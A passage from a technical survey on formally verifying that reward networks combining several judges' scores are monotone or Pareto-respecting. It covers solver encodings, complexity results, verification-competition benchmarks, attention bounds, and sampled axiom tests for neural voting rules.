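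Plotting the reward against one score at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, using a network that predicts reoffending from criminal records. For one person's record, the predicted risk rose with each of the four features that should raise it when the other features were held fixed. But a second record had a higher predicted risk than the first, even though it was no higher on any of those four features and identical on the rest. The plots missed this because each varied only one feature, and the two records differed in more than one.

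### Activation patterns

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,s)$, so it is off when its input $s$ is negative and passes $s$ through when it is on. An activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, the network is a linear function with a constant slope in each input. If $k$ units can be either on or off within the box, there are up to $2^k$ patterns to consider.

A network with two units is enough to show how this works:

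$$f(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the scores from two judges, measured from each judge's average so that they can be negative.

| First unit | Second unit | Where this happens | Slope in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | $x+y>0$, $x<1$ | 1 |
| on | on | $x+y>0$, $x>1$ | 0.5 |
| off | off | $x+y<0$, $x<1$ | 0 |
| off | on | $x+y<0$, $x>1$ | −0.5 |

If both scores lie between 0 and 2, then $x+y$ is never negative and the first unit never switches off. Only the second unit can switch on or off, so the slope in $x$ is either 1 or 0.5, and $f$ is monotone in $x$. If $y$ can fall to −2, all four on/off patterns occur and this proof no longer applies. At $y=-2$, raising $x$ from 1.5 to 1.8 lowers the reward from −0.25 to −0.40.

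Now let $y$ range from −0.9 to 2, with $x$ still between 0 and 2. Both units are undecided, so there are four candidate patterns. The harmful one requires $x>1$ and $x<-y\le0.9$, which is impossible, so $f$ is monotone in $x$ on this box. To prove this, a verifier must show that the harmful pattern cannot occur. A linear program can easily test any single pattern, because the conditions are linear inequalities, but the number of patterns can reach 1,024 for ten undecided units and about $3.4\times10^{38}$ for 128.

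### Handing the problem to a solver

Mixed-integer linear programs, which Berker and colleagues used for committees, let a solver search the patterns without listing them all. Suppose a unit's input $s$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$. Its output $v$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ exactly when some $z\in\{0,1\}$ satisfies

$$v\ge0,\qquad v\ge s,\qquad v\le Uz,\qquad v\le s-L(1-z).$$

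If $z=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $v=s$, and the first then requires $s\ge0$. If $z=0$, the first and third force $v=0$, and the second requires $s\le0$. So $z$ indicates whether the unit is on. Writing these constraints for every unit in both copies turns the two-copy query into a mixed-integer program.

Liu and colleagues use a condition on the derivative instead, which needs only one copy. A ReLU network is monotone in input $i$ if its slope in that input is never negative, wherever the slope exists. For one hidden layer, $N(u)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_j)$ with $s_j=w_j\cdot u+b_j$, the slope is the sum of $a_jw_{ji}$ over the units that are on. The solver minimises it:

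$$\min_{u,z}\ \sum_j a_j\,w_{ji}\,z_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_j(1-z_j)\le s_j\le U_jz_j,\quad z_j\in\{0,1\},\quad u\in A.$$

If the minimum is at least 0, the network is monotone in that input. Ten judges require ten such programs.

For $f$ on the box with $y\ge-0.9$, the solver minimises the slope $z_1-0.5z_2$. It first lets $z_1$ and $z_2$ take fractional values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program, and gets a minimum of −0.475. This is only a lower bound on the true minimum, and because it is negative, it neither proves nor disproves monotonicity. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. With $z_2=0$, the slope is at least 0. With $z_2=1$, $x$ is at least 1, so $x+y$ is at least 0.1, $z_1$ must be 1 and the slope is 0.5. The true minimum is 0, which proves monotonicity after a single split. On larger networks, the fractional version provides a lower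 bound at every stage, and the solver can stop as soon as this bound reaches 0.

The derivative condition can report a false violation where several units switch at once. If $y$ can go as low as −1, both units have an input of 0 at $(1,-1)$, and the constraints allow each $z_i$ to be 0 or 1. The solver can then set $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$ and report a slope of −0.5, although $f$ never decreases on this box. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, guard against this by moving each counterexample into the interior of a linear region and recomputing the slope. The two-copy query doesn't have this problem because it compares actual outputs.

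Derivatives are also harder to encode in deeper networks, because the slope is a sum of products of on/off variables, with one product for each path from the input to the output. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 8,000 such paths, and Liu and colleagues' direct encoding gives each path its own variable. The two-copy query needs at most 120 on/off variables for the same network.

### Why checking is co-NP-complete

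A proof that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete has to show that every violation has a short certificate and that some networks are as hard to check as any problem in co-NP.

The certificate can list the units that are on in each of the two copies of the network. Fixing this pattern makes both copies linear, so a single linear program either finds suitable inputs or shows that the pattern contains none. If the program has a solution, it has one whose numbers are short enough to write down in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) gives this argument for queries about one network.

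For the other half, Wurm turns a propositional formula into a network that is monotone exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The formula consists of $m$ clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The construction has four steps:

1. Each variable $p$ gets an input $z_p$. Two ReLU units compute $2z_p-1$, cut off below 0 and above 1, as the truth value of $p$. Two more do the same with $1-2z_p$ for "not $p$".
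2. For each clause, two units add the truth values of its three literals and cut the sum off at 1.
3. Another unit adds up the clauses to give $M(z)$, and the next computes $g(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(M(z)-(m-1))$.
4. An extra input $t$ between 0 and 1 enters the last unit, which outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z)-t)$.

When all the $z_p$ are 0 or 1, $M$ counts the satisfied clauses. Other values cannot raise $M$ above the largest count that 0s and 1s can reach. If a clause is false after rounding every input to 0 or 1, all its literals had truth value 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing to $M$. For example, if the clauses are "$p$" and "not $p$", one of the two truth values is always 0, so $M$ never exceeds 1.

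If no assignment satisfies the formula, $M$ never exceeds $m-1$, so $g$ and the output are 0 everywhere and the network is monotone. If some assignment satisfies it, $g$ equals 1 at that assignment, and raising $t$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A fast method for checking monotonicity would therefore also give a fast way to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

Wurm states the result for the single input $t$, but the construction also covers the Pareto-type property. In the unsatisfiable case, the output is constant, so it is monotone in every input. In the satisfiable case, the output fails to be monotone in one input, which is enough to violate the property.

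### Few inputs make the problem easier

A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network with 51 inputs and about 600 units. A reward network that combines three written principles has only three inputs, and with so few inputs the count of $2^k$ is far too high.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on at a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. With $d$ inputs, $k$ such boundaries divide the space into at most $\binom{k}{0}+\binom{k}{1}+\dots+\binom{k}{d}$ regions, and only the on/off patterns that occur in one of these regions need to be checked. The times in the table are for a computer that checks a thousand regions per second.

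| Inputs | Hidden units | Patterns on paper | Regions at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 5,489 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 349,633 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 30 hours |
| 10 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7,800 years |

Even this crude method would work for three principles and one hidden layer, but with ten judges and 128 units, the proof requires a solver that can discard many regions at once.

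Depth also increases the number of regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the order of $n^{hd}$ regions for a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units. This is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ and $h$ are fixed, but the exponent soon becomes prohibitive as they grow.

They also prove that visiting every region is close to the best one can do in the worst case, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the unproved assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time) is true. At a fixed depth, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and with few inputs it must grow with the number of layers. Their theorems concern questions such as whether a network's output is ever positive. Wurm's last step extends them to monotonicity. For a network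 $F$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(F(z)-t)$ is monotone for $t$ between 0 and 1 exactly when $F$ is never positive. This adds one input, $t$, and one layer.

### Sigmoids, rounding and noise

Sigmoid units have no on and off states, so there is no finite list of on/off patterns to check. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity for sigmoid networks is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions has no real solution. No known algorithm settles every exact query about these networks without assuming an unproved hypothesis. *Verisig* (2018) proves that, under mild assumptions about the weights, an algorithm can decide which outputs a network with one hidden layer can reach.

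Tolerating a small error makes verification considerably easier. As *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* recounts, deciding whether an output can come within a chosen distance of a threshold is NP-complete for sigmoids as well as ReLUs. Liu and colleagues handle sigmoids by bounding each unit's slope above and below with step functions, which again gives a mixed-integer program. This method never certifies a network that violates monotonicity, but it may fail to certify one that satisfies it. Finer steps reduce such failures but add variables to the program.

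Alsmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output can satisfy given linear constraints is still NP-complete when the weights and arithmetic use a fixed number of bits. An earlier result had suggested that rounding makes verification much harder, but they attribute the increase to that result's richer specification language, which can refer to individual bits.

Rounding can still change whether a particular network is monotone. In exact arithmetic, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1.4x)$ rises with a slope of 0.1 for positive $x$. If the computer rounds each product to one decimal place, the output falls from $0.2-0.1=0.1$ at $x=0.1$ to $0.3-0.3=0$ at $x=0.2$. A proof about real numbers therefore may not hold for the network as it runs on hardware.

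*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that deciding whether a network's output can exceed a threshold is co-NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness of such queries does not depend on perfectly tuned weights. In its setting, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial time on average for every such network, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems quickly, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

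The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. In the corresponding network, the maximum output is $m/60$ above or below the threshold, where $m$ is the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise is also proportional to $m$, but smaller, so it almost never changes the answer. The theorem does not cover monotonicity. Like all the hardness results here, it concerns networks built to be difficult, not networks trained on real data.

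### Training until the check succeeds

Liu and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence on trained networks. They train an ordinary network with a penalty on negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random points of the input box in each training step. The solver then computes the minimum slope. If that minimum is negative, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and retrain, repeating until a network passes.

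The criminal-records data has 13 features, four of which should raise the predicted risk. On this data, checking a network with 100 hidden units took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine. The certified network predicted 68.8% of test cases correctly, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same shape with only non-negative weights, the simplest architecture that is monotone by design. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so the signs of the weights alone would not have proved monotonicity.

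The direct check soon becomes impractical as depth increases. Liu and colleagues report that solvers fail to finish it within an hour for a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. They therefore split a deep network into blocks of two layers and require each block to be monotone. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing network. Training has to push every block towards monotonicity, which rules out some networks that satisfy the original condition.

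Alif and Afrin's results are less encouraging. They study federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data, on six tasks such as credit rating and heart disease. Their networks have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In preliminary runs, an exact mixed-integer solver did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with 80 on/off variables. For the main experiments, they instead searched for counterexamples and then used a method that repeatedly splits the input box, with 30 seconds for each rule.

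No network without built-in monotonicity was certified as monotone on any rule. For networks trained with no penalty, the search found real violations of 78% of the rules. Penalising negative slopes and feeding counterexamples back into training reduced this only to 63%. More solver time would not have certified the networks with violations, because they were not monotone. The remaining cases were undecided.

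Violations had nevertheless become rare in the networks trained with counterexamples, occupying less than 0.2% of the input box for each network, with 95% confidence. Even such a small region could matter in a reward network, because developers optimise the language model towards high rewards and may push it into the region where the reward is wrong.

The two studies are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues solved problems with 100 on/off variables in seconds, while Alif and Afrin's solver failed with 80. The second hidden layer explains part of the difference, since the slope is no longer a plain sum. Training also matters. Liu and colleagues kept increasing the penalty until the solver succeeded, whereas Alif and Afrin did not train for certifiability and note that doing so might change their result. Neither outcome follows from the worst-case theorems. A developer who can retrain the network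 and keep it shallow has a good chance of certifying it, but someone who receives a finished network with two or more hidden layers may well get no verdict.

A certificate also covers only one set of weights, so the network must be checked again after any further training or merging. Alif and Afrin give the example of two increasing functions, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$. Averaging their weights and biases, as federated learning does after every round, produces $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x/2+1)$, which decreases for all $x>-2$.

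### Checking a simpler network in place of the large one

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) proves that a model has a desired property without analysing the large network inside it. The model contains a backbone network of any size and two much simpler networks that compute a lower and an upper limit for the backbone's outputs. It clips the outputs to these limits and passes them to a linear output layer. During training, a solver looks for two inputs that violate the property, and it may place the clipped values anywhere between the limits. Each counterexample becomes a penalty. Once the solver proves that no counterexamples remain, the property holds whatever the backbone computes.

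For monotonicity, Francobaldi and colleagues tested nine synthetic functions of a single input, of the form $x+\alpha\sin(\omega x)$, and reached zero violations on all nine. This provides little evidence about a reward network with ten inputs.

The design also means that a model can pass an exact monotonicity check only if the backbone contributes nothing to the reward. The solver may pick the same input twice and place the clipped values where the output is highest the first time and lowest the second time. Unless the limits coincide, this counts as a fall in the output. The upper and lower limits must therefore agree, up to numerical precision, wherever they affect the output, which leaves the simple networks to determine the reward. Properties with a tolerance avoid this problem because they let the limits differ. For example, Francobaldi and colleagues also required that small changes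 to an image move the output by at most a fixed amount. A version of monotonicity that allows small drops in the reward would also let the limits differ.

### Reward networks in practice

There seems to be no published proof of monotonicity, or of PO over all inputs, for a reward network that developers have used in RLHF. The nearest work, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), uses the proof assistant Lean to show that reward models learned from preference data satisfy rationality axioms such as completeness and transitivity under stated conditions. Any model that gives each response a single number satisfies those two automatically, because numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive. These two axioms do not constrain how the model combines the views of different raters.

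Proving that a network like the one Sprejer and colleagues trained is monotone looks feasible. That network has one hidden layer and at most 128 units, close to the size that Liu and colleagues checked in seconds, although the check would have to cover all ten inputs instead of four. If the network failed, the developers could retrain it with a penalty for non-monotonicity.

The proof would apply to the scores, not to the judges that produce them. If a judge gives the same answer a different score on a second run, the set of unanimous pairs changes. A monotone network can also ignore a judge completely, just as a linear reward model can satisfy PO while giving a rater zero weight. Sprejer and colleagues found that the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions.

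That analysis used a second model, which adds up ten curves, one for each judge. Its monotonicity is much easier to check, because each curve depends on a single score and the total is monotone exactly when none of the curves falls. The additive model explained 57.5% of the variation in the simulated ratings and the neural network 57.8%, so the interactions between judges that make the network hard to verify added only 0.3 percentage points on this task.

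## Verifiers at the size of a language-model reward model

A network that combines ten judges' scores through 128 hidden units has about 1,500 parameters, whereas a reward model that reads the text itself is a full language model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias worked with one billion parameters, Min and colleagues worked with eight billion, and the reward models built on Gemma-2B are between those sizes.

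The annual neural network verification competition is the best measure of what current tools can handle. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on up to 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

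### Bound propagation and branching

Instead of handing the whole network to a mixed-integer solver, the leading tools compute limits on its output and split the problem only where those limits are too loose. Two inputs are enough to show how this works. Let $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$N(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y).$$

The task is to prove that $N$ never exceeds 2.5. Its true maximum is 2.

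The method that needs the least computation passes intervals from layer to layer. Both $x+y$ and $x-y$ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and the total is at most 4. This limit is too high because the method bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same $x$ and $y$. They cannot both output 2, since one would need $y=1$ and the other $y=-1$.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs. If a unit's input $s$ lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, then its output never rises above the straight line through the two endpoints:

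$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)\le\frac{U}{U-L}(s-L).$$

Here the line is $s/2+1$ for both units. Adding the two lines cancels $y$ and gives $N\le x+2$, so $N$ is at most 3. This is tighter than the bound of 4, but not tight enough to establish a bound of 2.5.

The tool then branches on the sign of $x+y$. If $x+y$ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so $N\le2$. If $x+y$ is not negative, the first unit outputs exactly $x+y$, but the tool's upper limit on $N$ is still 3, so it also branches on the sign of $x-y$. If $x-y$ is not negative, $N=2x$; otherwise $N=x+y$. $N$ is at most 2 in all three cases, which proves the property. Given enough time, branching can prove or disprove any such property of a ReLU network.

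*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the two refinements behind the winning tool's name. The α step tunes the slope of the line that bounds each undecided ReLU from below, which may be anything between 0 and 1. The β step builds each case's defining condition, such as $x+y\ge0$, into the bounds, so the tool needs no separate linear program for each case. A GPU can then process thousands of cases at once.

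To check monotonicity, a verifier bounds the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network. Until this year, the competition's standard language could not express a property that applies one network twice. The new version can, so PO can also be written directly over a network's inputs.

### What the tools solved

The table shows a selection of benchmarks and the number of problems that α,β-CROWN settled.

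| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | same class throughout a box of embeddings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | monotonicity | 50 of 50 |
| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | same class after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Collins RUL, wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | robustness, local monotonicity, output ranges | 62 of 62 |
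| NN4Sys, databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | error limits, monotonicity | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | same class after small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | same class after pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let a single pixel vary, while others let every pixel vary slightly. If the allowed change is small enough, few units can switch on or off, and the network behaves almost like a linear function.

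The transformers are small even by the competition's standards. One has two layers and the other three, and they read an image as 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. To make verification manageable, the benchmark's designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation. The 61% success rate understates the winner's ability, because the designers had removed the images that could already be verified with a basic bound.

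Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. On a different benchmark, seven of ACT's verdicts were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so its perfect score deserves some caution.

The results on monotonicity are encouraging for small networks. NN4Sys includes properties that require a larger output for the larger of two inputs, and the winner proved every property in that benchmark. The Collins problems check monotonicity only for shifts of 5–20% from a recorded input. On the aircraft networks, four tools found a violation in all 50 cases, which shows how easily tools can refute monotonicity for such networks but not how hard it would be to prove.

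One benchmark translates random propositional formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, much as the proof of co-NP-completeness does. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Tools can therefore solve many moderately sized problems of the same form as the hard ones, despite the worst-case hardness.

### Attention

In a transformer, each token computes a score for every token it can attend to, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The token then takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. This average is hard to bound because every weight depends on all the scores, and the scores are products of quantities that vary with the input.

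*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose three tokens contribute the values 1, 2 and 6, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and $\ln 3$. The exponentials of the scores then lie between 1 and 3, so every softmax weight is at least $1/7$. This fact alone implies that the weighted average is at least $9/7\approx1.29$. If we also use the facts that each weight is at most $3/5$ and that the weights sum to 1, the lower bound rises to about 1.97. The true minimum is $15/7\approx2.14$, which occurs when the first two scores are $\ln 3$ and the third is 0.

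The minimum always occurs when the tokens with the smallest values get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest. For $K$ tokens, a tool therefore has to compare only $K+1$ candidates instead of $2^K$. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can find a better limit using only a separate range for each score.

The improvement was large in small models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. When every pixel could change by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 46.5% to 92.5% for a model with 49 tokens. The method helped less on harder tasks. For a model with one full transformer block that recognises ten types of clothing, the share of all images with a proof rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, although the model classified 70.8% correctly. The remaining looseness comes from other parts of the verifier, which, for example, ignores correlations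 between scores. None of these models has the many interacting blocks of a language model.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with pretrained language models. They represent the possible values inside the network as polynomials in shared variables, which preserves the dependence between the two factors of each attention score. For BERT-tiny, a small model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they certified that the output stayed the same for 95% of samples, taking 0.7 seconds per sample. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, they certified the most likely next token for 45 of 50 samples against the 20 leading candidates, but for only 20 of the 50 against the full vocabulary.

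These "certified" results depend on an error estimate that isn't guaranteed. To handle several layers, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input and allows for the approximation's error. The researchers estimate that error by sampling, then multiply the estimate by 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 cases, but sampling can miss the worst error. The researchers also derive a guaranteed limit on the error, which would make the result a proof. In a small four-layer transformer, however, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that limit, so using the limit would make the bounds much looser.

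Verification time also rises steeply with model size. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, checking which token receives the most attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per sample. The method certified 41% of these cases, although up to 91% may have been stable, based on a search for counterexamples. A reward model with eight billion parameters is more than 20 times as large as GPT-2 medium.

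### Would more hardware help?

Memory is one limit. At four bytes per parameter, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB, more than the competition GPU can hold. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore spread verification across two GPUs, using two methods adapted from large-model training.

The first method divides both the weights and the matrices that carry the linear bounds across GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, which has more than a billion weights, peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. Current hardware can therefore run a single pass of bound propagation through a billion parameters.

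Depth causes more trouble, and language models have dozens of layers. This method uses plain intervals in some layers to avoid heavy communication between the GPUs. In networks with 256 units per layer, the resulting limits matched the single-GPU limits almost exactly at two layers, but differed by up to about 6 at four layers and by almost 800 at six. The limits remain valid, but at six layers they are too wide to be useful for comparing two rewards.

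The second method stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the whole matrix only when a layer needs it. It produces exactly the same limits as running on a single GPU. For eight layers of 4,096 units, peak memory fell from 16.7 to 10.2 GB.

This saving disappears once the tool starts branching, because it then needs a tuned slope for each undecided unit in each open case, and these slopes use far more memory than the weights. In one network with 1.5 MB of weights, peak memory reached 1,537 MB when the tool handled 4,096 cases at a time. Dividing the weights between two GPUs left the peak at 1,541 MB on each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes instead. Transformers make the problem worse because they apply the same weights to every token, so doubling the length of a text doubles the number of units to bound without adding any weights.

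Even with unlimited memory, the number of cases can double with each split. When it does, a thousand times as much computing power allows only about ten more levels of splitting. That could settle a problem whose bounds are nearly tight, but would make little difference when the bounds are off by hundreds.

Developers can instead train a network so that its bounds stay tight, though this lowers its accuracy somewhat. One competition benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. For the same architecture trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across the benchmark's six networks, α,β-CROWN still exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 2,994 of 60,000 problems.

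Better software may help more than better hardware. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no wrong verdicts. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. If AI can produce a competitive verifier that quickly, it may also speed up the search for tighter bounds on transformers. The gap in size could then close faster than one would expect from the field's history, although no tool has yet proved a property of a language model with billions of parameters.

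### From one neighbourhood to every text

Most of these proofs cover a small region around one input, whereas PO and input monotonicity apply to all inputs. Covering every input with local proofs is infeasible in high dimensions. The vision transformer problems let each of 3,072 colour values change by 1/255 in either direction. Covering all possible images with boxes of this size would take about 128 intervals for each colour value, or $128^{3072}\approx10^{6473}$ boxes in total.

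Proofs that cover the whole input space exist for networks with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark has 12 problems about whether safety conditions for control systems hold in every state. The systems have two to six inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems. A reward network that combines ten judges' scores has only a few more inputs, but a 100-token text becomes 76,800 input numbers in GPT-2 small.

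For text, a local proof can also give no more information about real texts than running the model once on the original text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues allow each number in a token's embedding to change by 0.001 to 0.002, which is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region covered by the proof contains no other text.

SafeNLP uses larger regions. Its designers took sentences from two datasets, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn them all into vectors. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box that contains the vectors of its variations. The property to verify is that a small network puts every point in the box into the same class. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

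A refutation here is a point in a 30-dimensional space, and that point may not correspond to any sentence. The box can also contain sentences with a different meaning and leave out paraphrases that nobody generated. The verified network has only 4,000 parameters because the proof excludes the much larger model that produces the vectors.

A verifier could also reason about strings of tokens directly. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every permitted string. They see a way to avoid this only if the permitted strings have a compact description, such as a pattern a finite-state machine can recognise.

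One proposal is to approximate a transformer with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numbers. Established algorithms can analyse such machines, but building one requires a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of one token each produce about $10^{10}$ entries, and two tokens each produce $10^{20}$. The construction also covers only one-layer transformers, so it is not yet a practical way to avoid enumerating strings.

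### Unanimity has no formula

Suppose a future verifier could handle a model of any size and all strings of up to 100 tokens. To check PO, it would still need the axiom as a formula:

$$\forall x,y,y':\quad \text{every rater prefers } y \text{ to } y' \text{ on } x\;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y)>r(x,y').$$

Existing tools can express the right side, which compares two outputs of a network. The left side is a fact about people, and no known set of inequalities on tokens or embeddings picks out exactly the pairs on which all raters agree. Using faster hardware would not solve this problem.

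A formula can represent discrete text, but it lacks the raters' judgement. It can require real tokens by using a 0/1 variable for each vocabulary entry at each position. The difficulty there is size, since 100 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens require ten million variables.

If raters' preferences are linear in a fixed embedding, a direction for each rater supplies the missing inequalities, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's test for PO over all directions. The proof then depends on the assumption of linearity.

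Another option is to replace the raters with language models that judge responses. The left side then becomes a statement about networks, and the competition's new language allows several networks in one property. With ten judges and one reward model, each applied to two responses, the query contains 22 copies of language models. A proof would show that the reward model follows the judges whenever they agree, but not that people agree with the judges, or even that a judge's verdict stays the same when the two responses swap places.

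A narrower option is to list changes that clearly make a response worse, such as replacing a correct date with a wrong one, and to require a lower reward after each change. If these changes produce a limited set of texts, a computer can run the reward model on all of them without bound propagation. Raters must still confirm that they all dislike each kind of change in every context where it is applied, because a user may want a wrong date in an exercise on spotting errors.

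## Testing axioms on samples

When there are too many cases to check, a tester can draw some at random and count the violations. An and Du note that researchers often evaluate neural voting rules this way. A neural voting rule is a network that takes a whole profile as input and returns the winners. Testing it on a new profile requires only a few runs of a small network, whereas testing the Bradley–Terry rule requires training a new reward model.

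### Networks that take a profile as input

In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) trained three kinds of network. A multi-layer perceptron receives the profile as one long vector, and a convolutional network receives it like an image with one column per voter. The third kind, a word embedding classifier, turns each ranking into a vector, averages the vectors and picks the winners from the average. The average does not depend on the order of the voters, so this network satisfies anonymity by design.

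Elections in the first experiment had up to 77 voters and 7 alternatives, and the networks had 0.5 to 1.8 million parameters. Later experiments used up to 55 voters and 5 alternatives, and networks with 46,000 to 232,000 parameters. The researchers chose the size of each election at random and then drew the rankings from one of four distributions. Under impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. The Mallows distribution clusters rankings around a reference ranking. The urn distribution makes a ranking more likely once a voter has drawn it. The Euclidean distribution places voters and alternatives at random in a plane, and voters prefer the alternatives closest to them.

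An axiom's score is the share of profiles that satisfy it, out of 400 sampled profiles to which it applies. For anonymity, the researchers reordered the voters of each profile 50 times at random, and the winners had to stay the same every time. For neutrality, they renamed the alternatives 50 times, and the winners had to change names accordingly. These scores can be too high because 50 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, such as the roughly $10^{73}$ possible orders of 55 voters. If 1% of the orders changed the winners, 50 random orders would include none of them about 60% of the time.

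The first experiment trained the networks to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland. A word embedding classifier reproduced plurality's winners on 95.4% of profiles but satisfied neutrality on only 80.5%, although plurality itself always satisfies it. Part of this gap arises because accuracy requires one correct answer per profile, while neutrality requires consistent answers across 51 versions of the profile that differ only in the candidates' names. If mistakes were independent across these versions, a network with 95.4% accuracy would get all 51 right only 9% of the time. The actual score is far higher, so the mistakes must cluster on certain profiles.

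All the networks scored 100% on PO, but this is weak evidence about reward models. In voting, PO only requires that an alternative not win if everyone prefers another to it, whereas a reward model must order every unanimous pair correctly. Unanimous pairs are also very rare in large random elections. Under impartial culture, more than 99% of the profiles to which the axiom applies have ten voters or fewer.

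### Training for the axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then tried to teach neutrality by adding copies of the training profiles in which they had renamed the alternatives and the winners. This did not reliably improve neutrality more than adding the same number of fresh profiles, and for two of the three architectures it nearly always did worse. The copies did reduce the need for fresh profiles, since the perceptron and the word embedding classifier were almost as accurate with 10% fresh profiles and 90% copies as with fresh profiles alone.

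Putting the axioms into the loss, with no existing rule to imitate, worked better. For PO, the loss is the sum, over all unanimous pairs, of the probability that the network assigns to the worse alternative winning. To make the word embedding classifier neutral, the researchers ran it on every renaming of the alternatives (at most 120) and averaged the outputs.

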